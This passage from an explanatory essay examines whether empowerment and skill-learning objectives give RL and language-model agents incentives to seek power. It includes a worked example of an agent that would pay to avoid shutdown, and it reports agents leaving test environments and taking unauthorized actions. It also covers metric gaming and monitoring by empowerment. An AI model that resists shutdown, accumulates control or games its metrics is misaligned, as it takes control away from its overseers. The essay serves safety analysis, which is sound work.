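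Under the second view, an ordinary skill learner with resets should come out of pretraining with no preference for keeping options open. Under the third, a task reward should then create that preference if keeping options open helps with the task. The first view would apply to the pretrained agent only if pretraining had rewarded it for keeping options open.

### An intrinsic reward that stays on

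An agent can keep receiving an intrinsic reward after pretraining only while it is still learning, either in a second stage of training or after its release. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to methods that combine a task reward with an information-based one.

The effect depends on which intrinsic reward the designer keeps. A discriminator's score would still favour distinguishable outcomes, so the agent might keep breaking vases, but if the environment resets, it would gain nothing from accumulating options, which fits the second view. A reward for potential empowerment would give the agent a lasting reason to seek power, as the first view predicts.

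Even a small weight on potential empowerment can matter. Suppose the agent can stay at a hub with 2 bits of potential empowerment, or enter a closet with no exit, where its empowerment is zero but its task gives a reward of 1 per step. If each bit adds β to the reward per step, the agent stays at the hub instead of doing the task when 2β > 1. At β = 0.1, it enters the closet and does the task, and the intrinsic reward appears harmless.

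Now suppose the agent has a different task, which it can finish at the hub. Once the task gives no more reward, the agent can still expect a discounted total of 0.1 × 2 × 20 = 4 from staying there, with γ = 0.95, and nothing if someone switches it off. It would therefore accept any penalty below 4 to avoid shutdown. Tests run while the task still gave reward could easily miss this incentive.

### A policy that moves to option-rich states first

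An agent like SEE can also keep its seeking policy. When switched on, such an agent would move to a good position, gather what it could, and wait for a task before using a skill. The first view applies here without any later reward, because pretraining has already taught the agent to seek influence and resources. Turning off the empowerment reward would not change this behaviour without further training.

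A designer might have good reasons to want an agent that moves to a central state and adapts from there. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe this as a benefit that existing skill learners do not provide on their own. Unlike the 2021 theorem, their guarantee assumes that the agent picks the best of its finished skills without further training.

That guarantee is only a lower bound. In small experiments, Ji and colleagues found that the bound was tighter when the agent had stronger control and looser when it had more distinct skills. The bound is therefore least informative when an agent has very many skills, which is also when a designer might most want the agent to prepare for unknown tasks.

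The habit of waiting can also survive further training. Suppose pretraining leaves an agent at a hub 96% of the time and in each of four rooms 1% of the time. A task then gives a reward of 2 in one room and 0 everywhere else. Under the idealized rule, the agent increases its time in that room to only about 7% and still spends about 90% at the hub. A skill learner that started with 20% in each of the five places would spend about 65% of its time in the rewarded room.

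### How far this reaches current agents

Researchers are still developing mutual-information skill learning for robots and games. Ji and colleagues built SEE on contrastive successor features, a 2025 method, and cite GenDa, a 2026 method that uses a similar classifier. Belikov has proposed, but not tested, an agent that would develop motor skills through exploration before it pursued goals. The experiments described so far took place in simulation. They don't show that any robot or game agent in commercial use has had this kind of pretraining, though companies may not publish such details.

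Work on language models is more relevant to current systems. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a mutual-information reward, to make a model's repeated attempts at a problem differ. Five attempts are of little use if they all make the same mistake. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is about 83%. If all five always succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 30%.

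A short prefix tells the model which numbered strategy to use, and this number plays the role of the skill code z. For a problem x and an answer made up of text fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, the mutual-information reward is

Σₜ log [p(yₜ | x, z, earlier text) / p(yₜ | x, earlier text)]

The denominator averages the probability over all the strategies, so the reward is higher when an answer is much more likely under its own strategy than under the others. The full reward also includes a term for a correct answer and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

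On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised Qwen 2.5-7B's chance of getting at least one of several attempts right by an average of 3.4%, without reducing its accuracy on single attempts. A Llama model also improved, but a smaller model already trained for mathematical reasoning got worse.

UpSkill shows that designers can train a language model on a skill-learning objective, but it provides almost no evidence about power-seeking. The "states" are pieces of text, and each problem ends with an answer, so the model has no resources to keep for the next one. The reward can also favour trivial differences, as with the half-cheetah's poses. If five strategies began with different words but then used the same calculation, the mutual information would be about 2.3 bits, but the chance of a correct answer would not improve. The paper's theorem linking mutual information to success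 excludes this case by assuming that answers with different distributions also have different chances of being right.

A language-model agent that could use a computer would have many more ways to make its skills distinguishable. For example, if the classifier received the state of the file system, deleting a file could identify a skill as clearly as creating one. Another line of work aims instead to increase human control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites a 2025 paper, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which applies empowerment to individual pieces of text.

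In 2026, AI laboratories reported unauthorized actions by some of their agents. Those agents were trained on tasks, so the incidents do not test whether task-agnostic control objectives produce power-seeking.

### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Song and colleagues measured the empowerment of existing agents and did not train any agent to increase it. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they define effective empowerment as the average information that an agent's next action carries about the state at a random later time, given the current state. This definition uses a single action in place of the skill code used elsewhere.

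The EELMA method estimates empowerment from text descriptions of situations and actions, which it converts into lists of numbers. It then learns two scores for how well a later observation fits what came before, one that takes the agent's action into account and one that doesn't. The average difference between the scores is the estimate. In two small text-based games, where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states in much the same order as the direct calculations.

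The agents received many different goals, which made their actions vary. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, however powerful its position. The score therefore measures the control agents exercise under a range of instructions, not the potential empowerment of the positions they reach.

Empowerment generally rose with performance, with important exceptions. In tests on copies of real websites, the two were closely related in three of the four areas and unrelated in the fourth. One model had high empowerment in a copy of Reddit but failed at its tasks, because in 43 of 106 runs it left the test environment for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues attribute this largely to the model confusing the copy with the original. In a customer-service test where every model did very badly, smaller models had higher empowerment because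 they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

The researchers' most relevant example for power-seeking is a login. They removed automatic access to the administration pages of an online shop, so the agent had to find a username and password and enter them before it could do its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error.

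The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. This makes sense because a username alone gives no access. The result suggests the measure could help a monitor notice when an agent gains control over more of a system, even if nobody has listed the relevant actions beforehand.

But the agent logged in because its task required it, and the standard instructions for these agents include the location of a page of credentials. The result therefore fits the third view and is not evidence of a drive for control. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power. They also note that the measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. An agent that persuaded an administrator to promise it access might not receive a higher empowerment score until it used that access.

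They suggest training language-model agents on this measure in future work, and warn that optimizing for empowerment could encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely. Such training would come much closer to testing the first view, especially if the reward favoured states with high potential empowerment.

### Design choices that change the risk

Frequent resets during pretraining can leave the agent with a habit of entering dead ends, which is dangerous if it will later work without resets. Removing the resets and crediting each skill with later rewards makes the agent more careful, but only by giving it a reason to preserve its options. A designer who wants caution without this broader incentive could keep the resets and penalize particular irreversible states, if there is a reliable way to identify them.

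The choice of which variables to score doesn't limit what the agent can use. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the classifier could receive only part of the state while the policies still received all of it. An agent scored only on a ball's position, for example, may still shut a door on someone who keeps moving the ball. Leaving people out of the scored variables is not enough to protect them.

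Constraints on skills can reduce harm, as the hazard experiments showed, but further training may weaken them. Suppose constraints have reduced a harmful outcome to one episode in a million. If a later task gives that outcome a reward of 10 and everything else 0, the idealized adaptation rule raises its share of episodes to about 2%. With a reward of 15, the share rises to about 77%. Freezing the skills would prevent this, but a controller could still combine safe skills in a harmful way, so the designer would have to constrain the controller as well.

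Removing the intrinsic reward before use takes away a direct incentive to gather more options, but the agent may keep gathering them anyway. Designers can deal with this more easily if they trained separate policies for seeking good positions and for using them. With SEE, for example, they could discard the seeking policy and keep the skills. If a single policy had learned from a mixture of task reward and potential empowerment, they would have to train the unwanted behaviour out.
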